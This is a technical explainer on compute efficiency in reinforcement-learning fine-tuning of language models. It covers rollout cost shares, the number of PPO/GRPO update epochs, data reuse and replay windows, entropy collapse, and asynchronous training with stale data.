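Let $G$ be the cost of generating and scoring a batch, including the switch, and $U$ the cost of one training pass over it. An iteration with $K$ update epochs then costs

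$$C(K) = G + K\,U.$$

Suppose $G$ is 95 and $U$ is 5. Going from one epoch to four raises the cost of an iteration from 100 to 115 but gives four times as many optimizer steps, so the cost per step falls by about 71%. If $G$ and $U$ are both 50, the iteration's cost rises from 100 to 250, and the cost per step falls by only 37.5%. In general, the saving per step is

$$\frac{G}{G+U}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

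so it can never exceed the share of a one-epoch iteration that goes to generating and scoring. In the OpenRLHF timings, that share is 60–71%, and four epochs would cut the cost per step by 45–53%.

These figures are upper bounds on the real saving, because a step on reused data usually teaches the policy less than a step on fresh data. Let $f$ be the value of a reused step as a fraction of a fresh one. Four epochs then achieve as much as $1 + 3f$ fresh epochs, and comparing costs shows that reuse pays only if

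$$f > \frac{U}{G+U}.$$

With $G = 95$ and $U = 5$, a reused step has to be worth only 5% of a fresh one. The threshold rises to 50% when $G = U$, and it is between 29% and 40% in the OpenRLHF runs. Extra epochs are therefore harder to justify when $G$ is smaller relative to $U$. If they make training unstable, $f$ would be negative, and no ratio of $G$ to $U$ could justify them.

### Measured shares of training time

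The figure of 95 for $G$ resembles a measurement in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, where rollouts took more than 95% of the time in PPO training with learned reward models. The main experiments used a 13-billion-parameter policy, responses of up to 1,024 tokens and batches of 64 prompts, on 128 or 256 of Google's TPU processors. Batches this small can't keep that much hardware busy. Raising the batch to 512 prompts, with the same number of optimizer steps, cut a run from 60 hours to 12. If everything except the rollouts took 3 hours in both cases, the rollout share fell from 95% to 75%.

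Software also affects the share of time that generation takes. Hu and colleagues found that it took 80% when they profiled a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In the table above, with vLLM and separate GPUs, generation alone took 47–61%. In NeMo-Aligner, a system without a KV cache that Sheng and colleagues tested, generation took up to 81% of the iteration.

More recent measurements come mainly from training on reasoning tasks, often with GRPO or other critic-free algorithms. Several fall between 58% and 72%. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four algorithms with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58–71% with the 7-billion-parameter version. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72% in two settings tested on competition mathematics.

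Response length explains much of the remaining variation. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that rollouts took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when responses could run to 16,000 tokens. The share exceeded 95% with limits of 32,000 tokens or more. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) reported lower shares in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They measured 49% on a workload based on production traffic with fairly short responses, and 58% on a version with long chains of reasoning.

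The rollout share is probably lower for PPO than for GRPO at the same response length, because PPO also trains a value model. This roughly doubles the computation in the update phase, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary RLHF responses are also much shorter than 16,000 tokens. A rollout share of 50–70% therefore seems more realistic than 95% for a current PPO setup with a fast generation program.

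Faster generation would further reduce the saving from reusing each batch. In speculative decoding, a cheap method proposes several tokens and the policy checks them in one pass. In experiments on competition mathematics, this made generation 1.77 times as fast in one setting, but the whole training step only 1.41 times as fast, because the other stages took as long as before. If $G$ is 70 and $U$ is 30, doubling the speed of generation lowers the maximum saving per step with four epochs from 52.5% to about 40%.

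### Waiting for the longest response

Part of the generation time is spent waiting for the longest responses, because the update phase can't begin until every response is complete. In reasoning tasks, a few responses are far longer than the rest. *EfficientRollout* timed one rollout phase with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Half of the responses were complete within about 10 seconds, 90% within 16 and 99% within 30, but the last one took about 123 seconds. For three quarters of the phase, the GPUs were working on at most 1% of the responses. The delay was shorter with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where 99% of the responses were complete after 30 seconds and the last after 88.

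More GPUs don't solve this, because each token in a response depends on the ones before it. The last responses also use the hardware inefficiently, since each read of the weights now produces only one or a few tokens. If the program divided the prompts among GPUs in advance, some GPUs finish early and sit idle. In one step that *History Rhymes* examined, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

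A low limit on response length reduces the problem. Hugging Face's summarization runs fixed every response at 53 tokens, so no response could hold up the others. Sheng and colleagues also fixed all responses at 1,024 tokens in their speed tests, to be fair to systems that handle varying lengths poorly, so their timings leave out a delay that a normal run would have. The delay can also change during training, because responses in reasoning runs tend to grow longer. A division of GPUs that worked well at the start may later become inefficient.

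When generation and training share GPUs, waiting for the longest responses to finish delays both phases. When they use separate GPUs, the training GPUs are idle throughout generation, even if all responses have the same length. Some systems avoid this by overlapping the phases, but they then train on responses generated by an older version of the model.

### Larger batches, more responses or more epochs

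A developer can get more training from each iteration of the loop by making more passes over the batch, adding prompts, or sampling several responses to each prompt.

Suppose a batch of 128 responses with minibatches of 64 gives two optimizer steps per epoch, and the developer wants eight steps. They could run four epochs on that batch or one epoch on 512 responses. Both options take eight steps from the old policy, so the last minibatch is about equally off-policy. The larger batch uses each response once instead of four times, but it requires generating four times as much text. This may take much less than four times as long if the GPUs had spare capacity. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that, in GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, generation time grew in proportion to batch size only above a certain threshold.

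*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares four PPO runs that used a learned reward model. All four used one update epoch and the same total number of optimizer steps. Each run's score is an average over 11 benchmarks.

| Prompts per batch | Responses per prompt | Responses per step | Steps per batch | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 64 | 8 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
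| 512 | 2 | 128 | 8 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

The larger prompt batch cut the time by 80% and lowered the score by 0.6 points. The paper attributes the partial recovery in the last row to the extra responses, but that run also took four steps per batch instead of eight. Doubling the responses without changing the number of steps made no difference. The results are at least as consistent with each additional step on the same batch slightly lowering the score, though the gaps are small and the table has no error ranges.

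The three faster runs also differed from standard PPO. The researchers first computed the log-probabilities and value predictions once for the whole batch of 512, but training became severely unstable because the value model didn't learn fast enough to give reliable advantages. They then switched to computing both just before each minibatch, using the current models. This resets the denominator of the probability ratio at every step, with the drawbacks described in the previous section. The result shows that large batches can save a lot of time, but not how well standard PPO would handle them.

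GRPO needs several responses per prompt. If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, their advantages are zero and, as Gholipour and colleagues note, the computation used to generate them is wasted. PPO can learn from a single response per prompt. Extra responses to the same prompt reduce the noise in its gradient, but responses to new prompts do too, and they also add variety.

These results favour enlarging the batch first, as long as the hardware can generate more responses in little extra time. Beyond that point, generation time rises in proportion to the number of responses, and extra epochs become more attractive if they don't harm training.

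### Keeping data from earlier iterations

PPO discards each batch after one update phase, but many other reinforcement learning methods train on experience from many past policies, stored in a replay buffer. These methods typically need less new data than PPO, but often need more computation and more careful tuning.

Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested a compromise that keeps the data from the last few iterations. Each minibatch contains equal amounts from each iteration. In the simpler of their two versions, the denominator of a sample's ratio is its probability under the policy that produced it. The program also keeps the original advantages and trains the value model only on the newest data.

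The researchers tested this on simulated robot tasks, not language models. The following table shows average final rewards over ten runs (higher is better). The window versions made four or eight times as many policy updates per iteration as ordinary PPO, so they also ran PPO with four and eight times its usual number of epochs.

| | Reacher | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
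| PPO | −4.35 | 2,430 | 2,530 | 4,330 |
| PPO, 4 times the epochs | −6.76 | 682 | 1,190 | 4,840 |
| Data from last 4 iterations | −4.25 | 3,740 | 3,220 | 5,960 |
| PPO, 8 times the epochs | −7.97 | 392 | 415 | 3,940 |
| Data from last 8 iterations | −4.15 | 3,650 | 2,130 | 5,870 |

Reusing data over a window of four iterations did better than PPO on all four tasks, while running four times as many epochs did much worse on three. Both approaches use each sample the same number of times, but the window spreads those uses over four iterations and mixes the sample with newer data, instead of using it repeatedly in one iteration. The window also helped on every task when larger minibatches kept the number of updates equal to PPO's, so the older data itself was useful.

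Reusing samples from eight iterations brought little further gain, and on Hopper it performed worse than PPO. Montenegro and colleagues suspect several causes. On Hopper, each iteration had 2,560 updates instead of 320, and only 8 of the 64 samples in each minibatch were new. Older samples are also more likely to be outside the clipping interval before the update phase starts, so they contribute less.

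Their second version divides by the average probability under all the policies in the window, which keeps more of the older samples inside the interval. But it can clip some of the newest samples starting at the first step. Neither version was consistently better. The second would be awkward for a large language model because the program has to evaluate the samples under every policy in the window, while the simpler version needs only the stored log-probabilities.

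The comparison with extra epochs is weak evidence about typical RLHF settings. PPO already used 10 epochs on Hopper, so the run with four times as many used 40, while Lambert lists two to six as typical for RLHF. PPO with extra epochs presumably also trained its value model for longer, whereas the window versions did not, so overfitting in the value model may have contributed to the collapse.

Language-model training can also save generation time by reusing only the parts of old responses that the current policy accepts. When a prompt comes up again in a later pass over the dataset, the new response often resembles the old one, as *SRT* observed. *SPEC-RL* (2025) therefore stores old responses and has the current policy check them. The standard rule for such checks always keeps a token that has become more likely, and keeps any other token with a probability equal to its new probability divided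 by its old one. At the first rejected token, the policy takes over and writes the rest. GPUs can check the stored text efficiently because it takes only a single parallel pass. In GRPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *SPEC-RL* reduced rollout time from 768 to 306 seconds per step.

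## How the number of update epochs affects training

Reusing a batch saves generation time, but each further pass tends to improve the policy less than the one before, and too many passes can make training fail. The number of passes that works varies widely. OpenAI's simulated robots learned well with 10 or 15 passes over each batch, while some language-model runs became unstable with more than one.

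### What changes with each pass

Each update epoch usually moves the policy further from the old policy, so the probability ratios spread out. The share of tokens outside the clipping interval can then rise quickly, for example when the changes in log-probability follow a bell curve centred on zero and the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Standard deviation of the log-probability changes | Ratios outside the interval |
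|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 5% |
| 0.20 | 31% |

In later epochs, the clip removes the gradients of more tokens, so the policy learns from fewer of them. This is one reason a gradient step on reused rollouts improves the policy less than a step on fresh ones.

The advantages also contain errors, and every epoch repeats them. Suppose a policy can open its answer in two ways, A and B, and each leads to a correct answer half the time. In a batch with four responses of each kind, three of the A responses are correct and only one of the B responses is, so the advantages favour A by chance. A second epoch on the same batch pushes the policy towards A again, whereas a new batch would be just as likely to favour B, which would tend to cancel the error.

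Accidents like this reduce entropy even though the policy learns nothing from them. When the probability $p$ of opening A is close to 0.5, the entropy is about $0.693 - 2(p-0.5)^2$. If each optimizer step moves $p$ by 0.01, one step from 0.5 reduces entropy by 0.0002. Four epochs of one step each on the same batch move $p$ by 0.04 in the same direction and reduce entropy by 0.0032. Four steps on separate batches partly cancel and reduce it by only 0.0008 on average, a quarter as much.

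Useful learning also reduces entropy, because the policy shifts towards answers that score well. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) measured the entropy change token by token in GRPO training with automatically checked answers. Updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it, and the net change was strongly negative in the first 50 steps.

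Entropy can also grow. A negative advantage takes probability away from the sampled token and spreads it over the others. If the policy had strongly favoured that token, its choices become more even, and repeated updates of this kind can make the text increasingly random. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, saw both kinds of failure when they took several optimizer steps on each batch. (This is a different team from the one that derived the error bounds for long responses.)

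The number of epochs also affects the value model. The first passes bring its predictions closer to the stored returns, which improves the advantage estimates in the next batch. With too many passes, it can start to memorize particular responses. If it has learned that one response to a prompt earned a reward of 1, it may predict nearly 1 as soon as that prompt appears again. A good new response would then receive almost no advantage, and an average one a negative advantage.

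### Extra epochs and extra minibatches

A program can take eight optimizer steps on a batch by splitting it into eight minibatches and training for one epoch, or by leaving it whole and training for eight epochs. Each response contributes to one step in the first case and to all eight in the second. Even with a single epoch, the policy changes slightly before the program reaches the later minibatches.

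Under plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, one small step on each of the eight minibatches would initially move the weights about as far as eight small steps on the whole batch. In both cases, the gradients add up to about eight times the average gradient of the whole batch.

The Adam optimizer changes this because it rescales gradients so that steps have roughly similar lengths. Eight steps along nearly the same gradient move the weights about eight step lengths. If the steps instead followed eight minibatch gradients pointing in completely unrelated directions, the total distance would be only about $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8 step lengths. Real minibatch gradients partly disagree, so the distance falls somewhere in between. For the same number of steps, extra epochs should therefore move the policy further than extra minibatches do, with more of that movement due to random features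 of one batch.

### Settings in published work

The following table covers PPO runs only.

| Source | Year | Task and reward | Update epochs | Steps per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | 2017 | Simulated robots | 10 | 320 |
| Schulman and colleagues | 2017 | Simulated humanoids | 15 | 60 or 240 |
| Schulman and colleagues | 2017 | Atari games | 3 | 12 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Summaries, learned reward | 4 | 4 |
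| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summaries, learned reward | 4 | at least 4 |
| InstructGPT team | 2022 | User requests, learned reward | 1 | 8 |
| Dubois and colleagues | 2023 | Instructions, learned reward | 2 | 4 |
| Hu and colleagues | 2024 | Instructions, learned reward | 1 | 8 |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 2024 | Instructions, learned reward | 1 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | Mathematics, checked answers | 1 | 1 |

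The first language-model papers used four update epochs, and several later ones used only one, below the range of two to six that Lambert gives as typical. The number of optimizer steps per batch did not fall in the same way. The InstructGPT team trained on each response once but split each batch of 512 into eight minibatches, so they took eight steps per batch, twice as many as Ziegler and colleagues.

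The learning rates also differ widely. The robot runs with 320 steps per batch used a learning rate of 0.0003. Dubois and colleagues started from at most 0.00001 and let it fall to zero, and Hu and colleagues used 0.0000005 for the policy. With such different rates, the epoch count alone is a poor measure of how hard a run trains on each batch. The rates don't show which run moved its policy further either, because a small robot network and a language model respond differently to the same learning rate.

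Recent GRPO runs on mathematics often take several steps per batch too. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used four minibatches per batch, and *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) describes runs with four and six. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse* compared GRPO with eight updates per batch to a version with one.

More epochs normally mean both more reuse of the data and more gradient steps, so comparisons of epoch counts need a control for the number of steps. *Headroom-Drift Replay* includes a similar control for replayed data. Adding 128 replayed responses to a batch of 256, with minibatches of 64, raises the number of steps from four to six, so a better result could come from the replayed data or from the two extra steps. The experiments therefore also include a version trained on 384 new responses, which takes six steps without replay.

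### Up to sixteen passes on mathematics problems

Çağatan and colleagues ran the most systematic test in language models. They trained 80 Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 math problems with automatically checked answers to compare GRPO to the quadratic penalty described earlier.

For 48 of these models, they used the TRL library, where each update epoch (which they call an "iteration") is one optimizer step. The runs covered three model sizes, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. These are the GRPO models' percentage scores on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

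| Model | Before training | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 0.2 | 50.6 | 55.8 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| 3B base | 67.3 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 46.2 | 22.0 |
| 7B base | 55.3 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.5B instruct | 52.8 | 58.0 | 54.4 | 37.0 | 10.0 |
| 3B instruct | 64.5 | 65.6 | 61.2 | 45.0 | 8.0 |
| 7B instruct | 75.6 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 8.0 |

Eight update epochs badly damaged the four smaller models, and sixteen damaged all six. The quadratic penalty delayed the damage but did not always prevent it. With the penalty and sixteen epochs, the 7B base model scored 20.6%, although the instruct version still scored 75.8%.

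The table also shows little benefit from reuse before the collapse. Going from two epochs to four raised three of the scores and lowered the other three, for an average change of about −0.1 points. A run with four epochs might still reach the same score after generating fewer responses, but we can't tell that from final scores.

The larger models seem to tolerate more reuse, but they also had a lower learning rate. Çağatan and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the 1.5B and 3B models and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the 7B models, whatever the number of epochs. The learning rate times the number of epochs roughly measures how far the policy can move on one batch. The smaller models held up at 12 × 10⁻⁶ (four epochs) and broke down at 24 × 10⁻⁶ (eight epochs), while the 7B models held up at 8 × 10⁻⁶ and broke down at 16 × 10⁻⁶. A single limit between 12 × 10⁻⁶ and 16 × 10⁻⁶ would fit all six rows, regardless of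 model size. We can't tell from these data whether model size or learning rate explains the difference, because no size was trained at two learning rates.

Two other features of the experiment may make reuse look worse than it would in other runs. The policy generated only three responses to each problem, so GRPO compared each response with just two others, and its advantages were very noisy. The runs in the table also had no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

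The other 32 models were trained to compare the effects of epochs and minibatches directly. Each was a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the verl library, using up to eight epochs and up to eight minibatches per batch. Eight minibatches in a single epoch did not cause GRPO to collapse, but eight epochs made it unstable, even though both settings can give eight optimizer steps per batch. Four epochs alone were stable, but combining them with more minibatches could cause a collapse. The share of clipped tokens grew with the number of epochs and the number of minibatches, and it rose sharply before a run became unstable.

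This supports the view that reusing responses is more harmful than taking the same number of steps on different ones. However, the average KL divergence between successive policies was a poor indicator of stability, since it was similar for GRPO and the quadratic penalty even though GRPO was much less stable. Using more epochs or minibatches also did not consistently increase reward on held-out problems.

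*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports less favourable results for minibatches. In training a reasoning model with checked answers, more optimizer steps per batch made entropy fall faster and generally lowered test scores, whether the steps came from more minibatches or from reusing each batch more times. The report attributes the harm to off-policy data, which both methods produce. This result is compatible with the more favourable one if extra minibatches do some harm without causing a complete collapse.

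The same report found that larger batches and more responses per prompt had only a minor effect on entropy. If random errors in the advantages were the main cause of the fall in entropy, larger batches should have slowed it considerably. The repeated accidents in the example above are therefore probably not the whole explanation, at least in those runs. Raising only the upper limit of the clip can also slow the fall. This lets rare tokens gain more probability, and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse* found that it preserves updates that increase entropy.

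### One step or several

Li and colleagues provide a larger record of failures, but their comparison is less controlled. They reviewed their own PPO training runs on mathematics and runs of a variant that replaced checked answers with the value model's scores. They kept the 74 runs that lasted at least 60 iterations.

A run counted as a failure if it collapsed, meaning its entropy fell below 35% of its starting value, or diverged, meaning its entropy rose above 180% of that value. The starting value was the average entropy over the first ten iterations.

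| Steps per batch | Rollouts per batch | Runs | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one | All sizes | 29 | 23 |
| One | Fewer than 1,024 | 20 | 8 |
| One | 1,024 | 25 | 0 |

Among the runs that took several steps per batch, the largest group took eight steps on each batch of 256 rollouts, and 12 of its 15 runs failed. All seven runs that used ordinary PPO with checked answers and took one step per batch remained stable.

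The table groups results by the number of optimizer steps, not epochs. Eight steps could mean one epoch of eight minibatches or two epochs of four, so the study can't show how much of the instability came from reusing responses.

The runs also differed in their starting policies, rewards and maximum response lengths, which ranged from 8,192 to 20,480 tokens. Most of the early runs with several steps had a higher upper clipping limit. Li and colleagues checked some of these differences and found that runs with several steps failed with three different starting policies, and that all eight runs with several steps and the ordinary clipping interval failed too.

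The experiments couldn't separate the effect of the safest setting, one step with 1,024 rollouts, from that of the improved final reward design, which was used in the same group of runs. None of the eight failures with one step used that reward or ordinary checked answers. Some of the stability may therefore come from better rewards and larger batches.

Some runs with several steps per batch may have crossed the entropy limit used to define failure partly because they had trained more. Policies normally lose entropy as they learn, and a run that takes eight steps per batch makes 480 policy updates in its first 60 iterations, compared with 60 for a run that takes one. The definition also ignores accuracy, so several runs whose test scores rose and later declined still counted as stable.

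Even so, 23 failures out of 29 is a high rate, and the contrast with the seven ordinary PPO runs is hard to attribute to the new reward. The clip never acts in runs with one step, so it can't explain their stability, which Li and colleagues attribute to small updates averaged over many rollouts. In the last ten iterations, the typical size of the policy gradient was 0.10 in the runs with one step and 1,024 rollouts, compared with 0.27 to 0.89 in the groups with several steps.

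Li and colleagues' result for eight steps seems to contradict Çağatan and colleagues' stable runs with eight minibatches. The tasks were similar, but Li and colleagues allowed much longer responses, where small changes in each token's probability can add up to a large change in the text. They also used a stricter test, since a run can lose two thirds of its entropy while its reward still looks normal. PPO also depends on a value model, so it can fail in ways that GRPO can't.

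The runs by Kim and colleagues show that several steps per batch can work in GRPO, at least for a while. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps and 4- to 14-billion-parameter models for 500, with four minibatches per batch. They stopped the larger models earlier because they learned faster and became unstable in longer training. Each batch contained 128 problems with 16 to 128 responses per problem. If the minibatch size of 32 is also measured in problems, each optimizer step averaged over at least 512 responses. Eight steps on 256 rollouts average over only 32 responses each if the program makes a single pass. Large minibatches may explain part of the difference in stability.

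### Learned reward models

Both of these mathematical studies used rewards or training conditions that differ from those of ordinary RLHF. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* is closer to ordinary RLHF. In pilot experiments with learned reward models, the researchers found that running several update epochs on each batch destabilized PPO, so they used one. They don't report how many epochs they tried or how the unstable runs scored.

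The paper also reports that training for more than one pass through the prompt dataset didn't improve overall performance and occasionally made training collapse. The policy generates new responses on each pass, so this is evidence about long training, not about reusing responses.

Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al., by contrast, used four update epochs successfully with rewards learned from human preferences. Batch size may partly explain the difference. Ziegler et al. averaged each step over 512 responses, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* averaged over 64. If the responses were equally variable, random errors in the average would be about $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, times as large with 64 responses, and further epochs would repeat those errors. Responses in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* were also much longer, at up to 1,024 tokens. No experiment isolates the effects of these differences.

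Dubois and colleagues used two update epochs after tuning their settings for stability and fast convergence. Their full run made ten passes over the prompts, for a total of 390 iterations and 1,560 optimizer steps. Performance typically peaked very early. Their account doesn't show whether using one update epoch would have changed when performance peaked or how high it got.

Hu and colleagues trained with one epoch and eight minibatches. The reward rose steadily, the KL divergence stayed stable, and the resulting model won 63.5% of comparisons with the supervised model it started from. Eight steps on each batch can therefore work with a learned reward, but the run used a very low learning rate and was not compared with one that used more epochs.

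The penalty for moving away from the reference model could make RLHF more tolerant of reuse than the mathematical experiments suggest. Li and colleagues used no such penalty, and neither did Çağatan and colleagues in the runs tabulated above. But the penalty stays fixed during each update phase, so it may act too late to prevent damage within a single phase.

None of these works reports measurements comparing several numbers of update epochs with a reward learned from human preferences. The advice to use one epoch in RLHF is therefore based on a brief report of pilot runs and on results from mathematics.

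### The case for reuse

PPO's original results give stronger support for reusing data. On 49 Atari games, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO, which made three passes over each batch, with A2C, which learns from new data without repeated passes, and ACER, which stores old experience and replays it. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in one. At the end of training, ACER had the highest average reward in 28 games, PPO in 19 and A2C in one, with one tie.

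The two algorithms that reuse data won nearly every game, but they also differ from A2C in other ways, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of reuse alone. The 2017 paper varied the clip and the KL penalty but kept the number of epochs fixed within each set of tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the number of epochs in their large study of control tasks and found that going over the data several times was important for learning from limited experience.

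Adding epochs eventually stops helping, even on robots. In the experiments by Montenegro and colleagues described in the previous section, quadrupling the number of epochs made PPO much worse on three of four tasks. But the useful range still seems wider than in the language-model experiments.

One reason may be that the runs control their step size differently. Schulman and colleagues used 15 epochs for the humanoid tasks and adjusted the learning rate to keep the KL divergence near a target. If many epochs moved the policy too far, the learning rate fell. A language-model run with a fixed learning rate has no such correction, so adding epochs increases the policy's total movement on each batch.

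The collapses above show that adding epochs without lowering the learning rate is risky, but they don't show that reusing data is itself harmful. A fair test would find the best learning rate separately for each number of epochs, then compare the scores and the amount of text generated. Four epochs at a quarter of the usual learning rate might move the policy about as far as one epoch at the full rate, while allowing the update direction to be corrected between steps. None of these language-model experiments reports such a test.

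Lowering the learning rate could remove much of the benefit of extra epochs. If four small steps only reproduce one large step, the extra epochs add computation with no benefit. Reusing a batch helps only if the policy learns more from it than it could in one well-chosen step.

### Separate epoch counts for the policy and the value model

PPO usually trains the policy and the value model for the same number of epochs, although they have different tasks. The policy's gradient depends on samples from the current policy, so it becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the one that generated the samples. The value model learns to predict stored returns, which remain valid measurements of the old policy's performance. It can therefore train on them for several epochs without changing the policy, provided the two models don't share weights.

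Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on the Procgen video games in *Phasic Policy Gradient*. Their algorithm trains the policy with PPO's clipped objective and periodically runs a separate phase that gives the value function additional epochs. One epoch was nearly always the best choice for the policy, or close to it. They concluded that ordinary PPO had benefited from several epochs on these games mainly because the extra epochs trained the value function. They added that more policy epochs would become useful if the learning rate were artificially low. The language-model studies do not test this interaction between epochs and learning rate.

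Language-model developers often give the value model more training by raising its learning rate, which makes each step larger without adding another pass over the data. Hu and colleagues set it 18 times as high as the policy's learning rate, and Li and colleagues set it 10 times as high.

The available evidence from language models suggests that value models learn too little more often than they overfit. For example, the value model learned slowly in the large-batch runs of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

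The value model in the runs by Li and colleagues also took a long time to become useful. Its average prediction matched the average return within about 20 iterations, but it kept getting better at telling good answers from bad ones for hundreds more. Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, it scored the correct one higher 76.5% of the time after 100 iterations and 84.2% after 900, compared with 50% for random guessing. Both models took one optimizer step per batch, so the value model might have learned faster with more steps per batch.

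Extra epochs for the value model alone would also take less time than extra epochs for both models. If each model accounts for half of the training time $U$, one policy epoch and four value epochs take $G + 2.5U$, compared with $G + 4U$ for four epochs of each.

The value model may need this extra training only early in a run. After 800 iterations, Li and colleagues froze it and used it both to compute advantages and, after some calibration, as the reward. After another 300 iterations of training this way, the policy answered 41.1% of test questions correctly on average, compared with 41.8% for ordinary PPO with checked answers and a value model that kept learning. The frozen model's ability to rank the policy's answers also did not decline significantly over this period. A fixed number of value epochs may therefore be too low at the start of a run and higher than necessary later.

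## Running generation and updates at the same time

A program that alternates between the two phases leaves GPUs idle, especially while the last long responses finish. Asynchronous training avoids much of this waiting by having some GPUs keep generating responses with a slightly old copy of the policy while others train the policy on completed responses. The drawback is that the policy no longer trains on its own latest output.

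### Two timelines

Suppose a program has two groups of GPUs. Generating and scoring a batch takes 60 seconds on the first group, and the update phase takes 40 seconds on the second. If the program alternates between the phases, an iteration takes 100 seconds. If it overlaps them, the first group starts a new batch as soon as it finishes the previous one, using the newest weights available.

| Batch | Generation (seconds) | Weights that generate it | Update phase (seconds) | Weights at the start of the update |
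|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–60 | Version 0 | 60–100 | Version 0 |
| 2 | 60–120 | Version 0 | 120–160 | Version 1 |
| 3 | 120–180 | Version 1 | 180–220 | Version 2 |
| 4 | 180–240 | Version 2 | 240–280 | Version 3 |

After the first batch, the program finishes an update phase every 60 seconds instead of every 100, so training runs about 1.67 times as fast. From the second batch on, the data is always one version old.

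Overlapping saves less time if the alternating program can use all its GPUs for both phases. Suppose the 60 seconds for generation and 40 for training were measured with every GPU working on each phase, and speed were proportional to the number of GPUs. Giving 60% of the GPUs to generation and 40% to training would make each phase take 100 seconds, the same total as alternating, so overlapping them would save nothing. Overlap helps in practice because generation doesn't scale this well, and extra GPUs can't shorten the wait for the longest response.

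Simple overlap still generates whole batches, so the generating GPUs wait for the longest response in each. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also removes this wait by having these GPUs work continuously and put finished responses into a buffer. The training GPUs take a batch, oldest responses first, whenever the buffer holds enough, and use each response once.

### Where staleness comes from

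Staleness, or lag, is the number of weight versions between the policy that generated the data and the policy that trains on it. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, split it into a part that builds up while the policy is writing a response and a part that builds up while the finished response waits in the buffer. (This is a different team from the ones behind the error bounds for long responses and the record of failed PPO runs.)

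Let $v_t$ be the version that generated token $t$, $c$ the trainer's version when the response was finished, and $j$ the version that trains on it. The average staleness of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j - v_t) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t)}_{\text{generation}} + \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{waiting}}.$$

Suppose version 10 generated the first 600 tokens of a response and version 11 generated the last 400. The trainer was at version 11 when the response finished and at version 14 when it used the response. The generation part is 0.6 versions and the waiting part is 3, for a total of 3.6.

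Waiting staleness grows when generation is faster than training. If the generators finish 11 batches in the time the trainer needs for 10, the buffer holds 10 surplus batches after 100 updates, and a new response then waits for about 10 updates. This backlog doesn't speed up training, because the trainer was already constantly busy. In a run by Li and colleagues with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, waiting staleness rose with the backlog while generation staleness stayed fairly stable.

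The simplest remedy is to stop the generators from running too far ahead. Fu and colleagues allow a new request only if

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta,$$

where $N$ is the total number of responses so far, including the new one, $B$ is the batch size, $i$ is the trainer's current version and $\eta$ is the largest lag allowed. With batches of 512, the trainer at version 10 and a limit of 4, the generators can start up to 7,680 responses, or 15 batches. The trainer will use the last of these batches at version 14, four versions after the responses could have started. A limit of 0 brings back ordinary alternation. A low limit can also slow generation down, because the generators may have to pause while a few very long responses hold up the next update.

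Li and colleagues instead discard some finished responses when the buffer is too full. Discarding the stalest ones introduces a bias against harder problems, which tend to need longer responses, because long responses become more stale during generation. Their method, PACE, therefore fully counts the staleness a response accumulates while waiting, but discounts the staleness from generation when newer weights still assign similar probabilities to the tokens already written.

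Papers measure lag in different units, so a lag of 8 can mean quite different amounts of change in the policy. A version in AReaL is one training step, which contains several minibatch updates, whereas in the single-response mathematics runs by Li and colleagues it is one optimizer step on 144 responses.

### Responses from several weight versions

When new weights arrive in AReaL, the generators interrupt the responses in progress, discard the KV cache, and recompute it with the new weights. They then continue each response from where it stopped, so one long response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

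Switching to new weights partway through a response breaks PPO's assumption that a single old policy generated the batch. But Fu and colleagues prove that interrupted generation is equivalent to sampling from one combined policy, which might follow version 10 of the weights for the first 600 tokens and version 11 after that. The program has to store each token's log-probability under the version that generated it, because recomputing them all with one set of weights would give wrong values for part of the response.

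The equivalence makes the ratio for each token well defined, but the data is just as stale. The first tokens of a long response may come from a much older policy than the last ones, and the combined policy differs between responses because the interruptions occur at different points.

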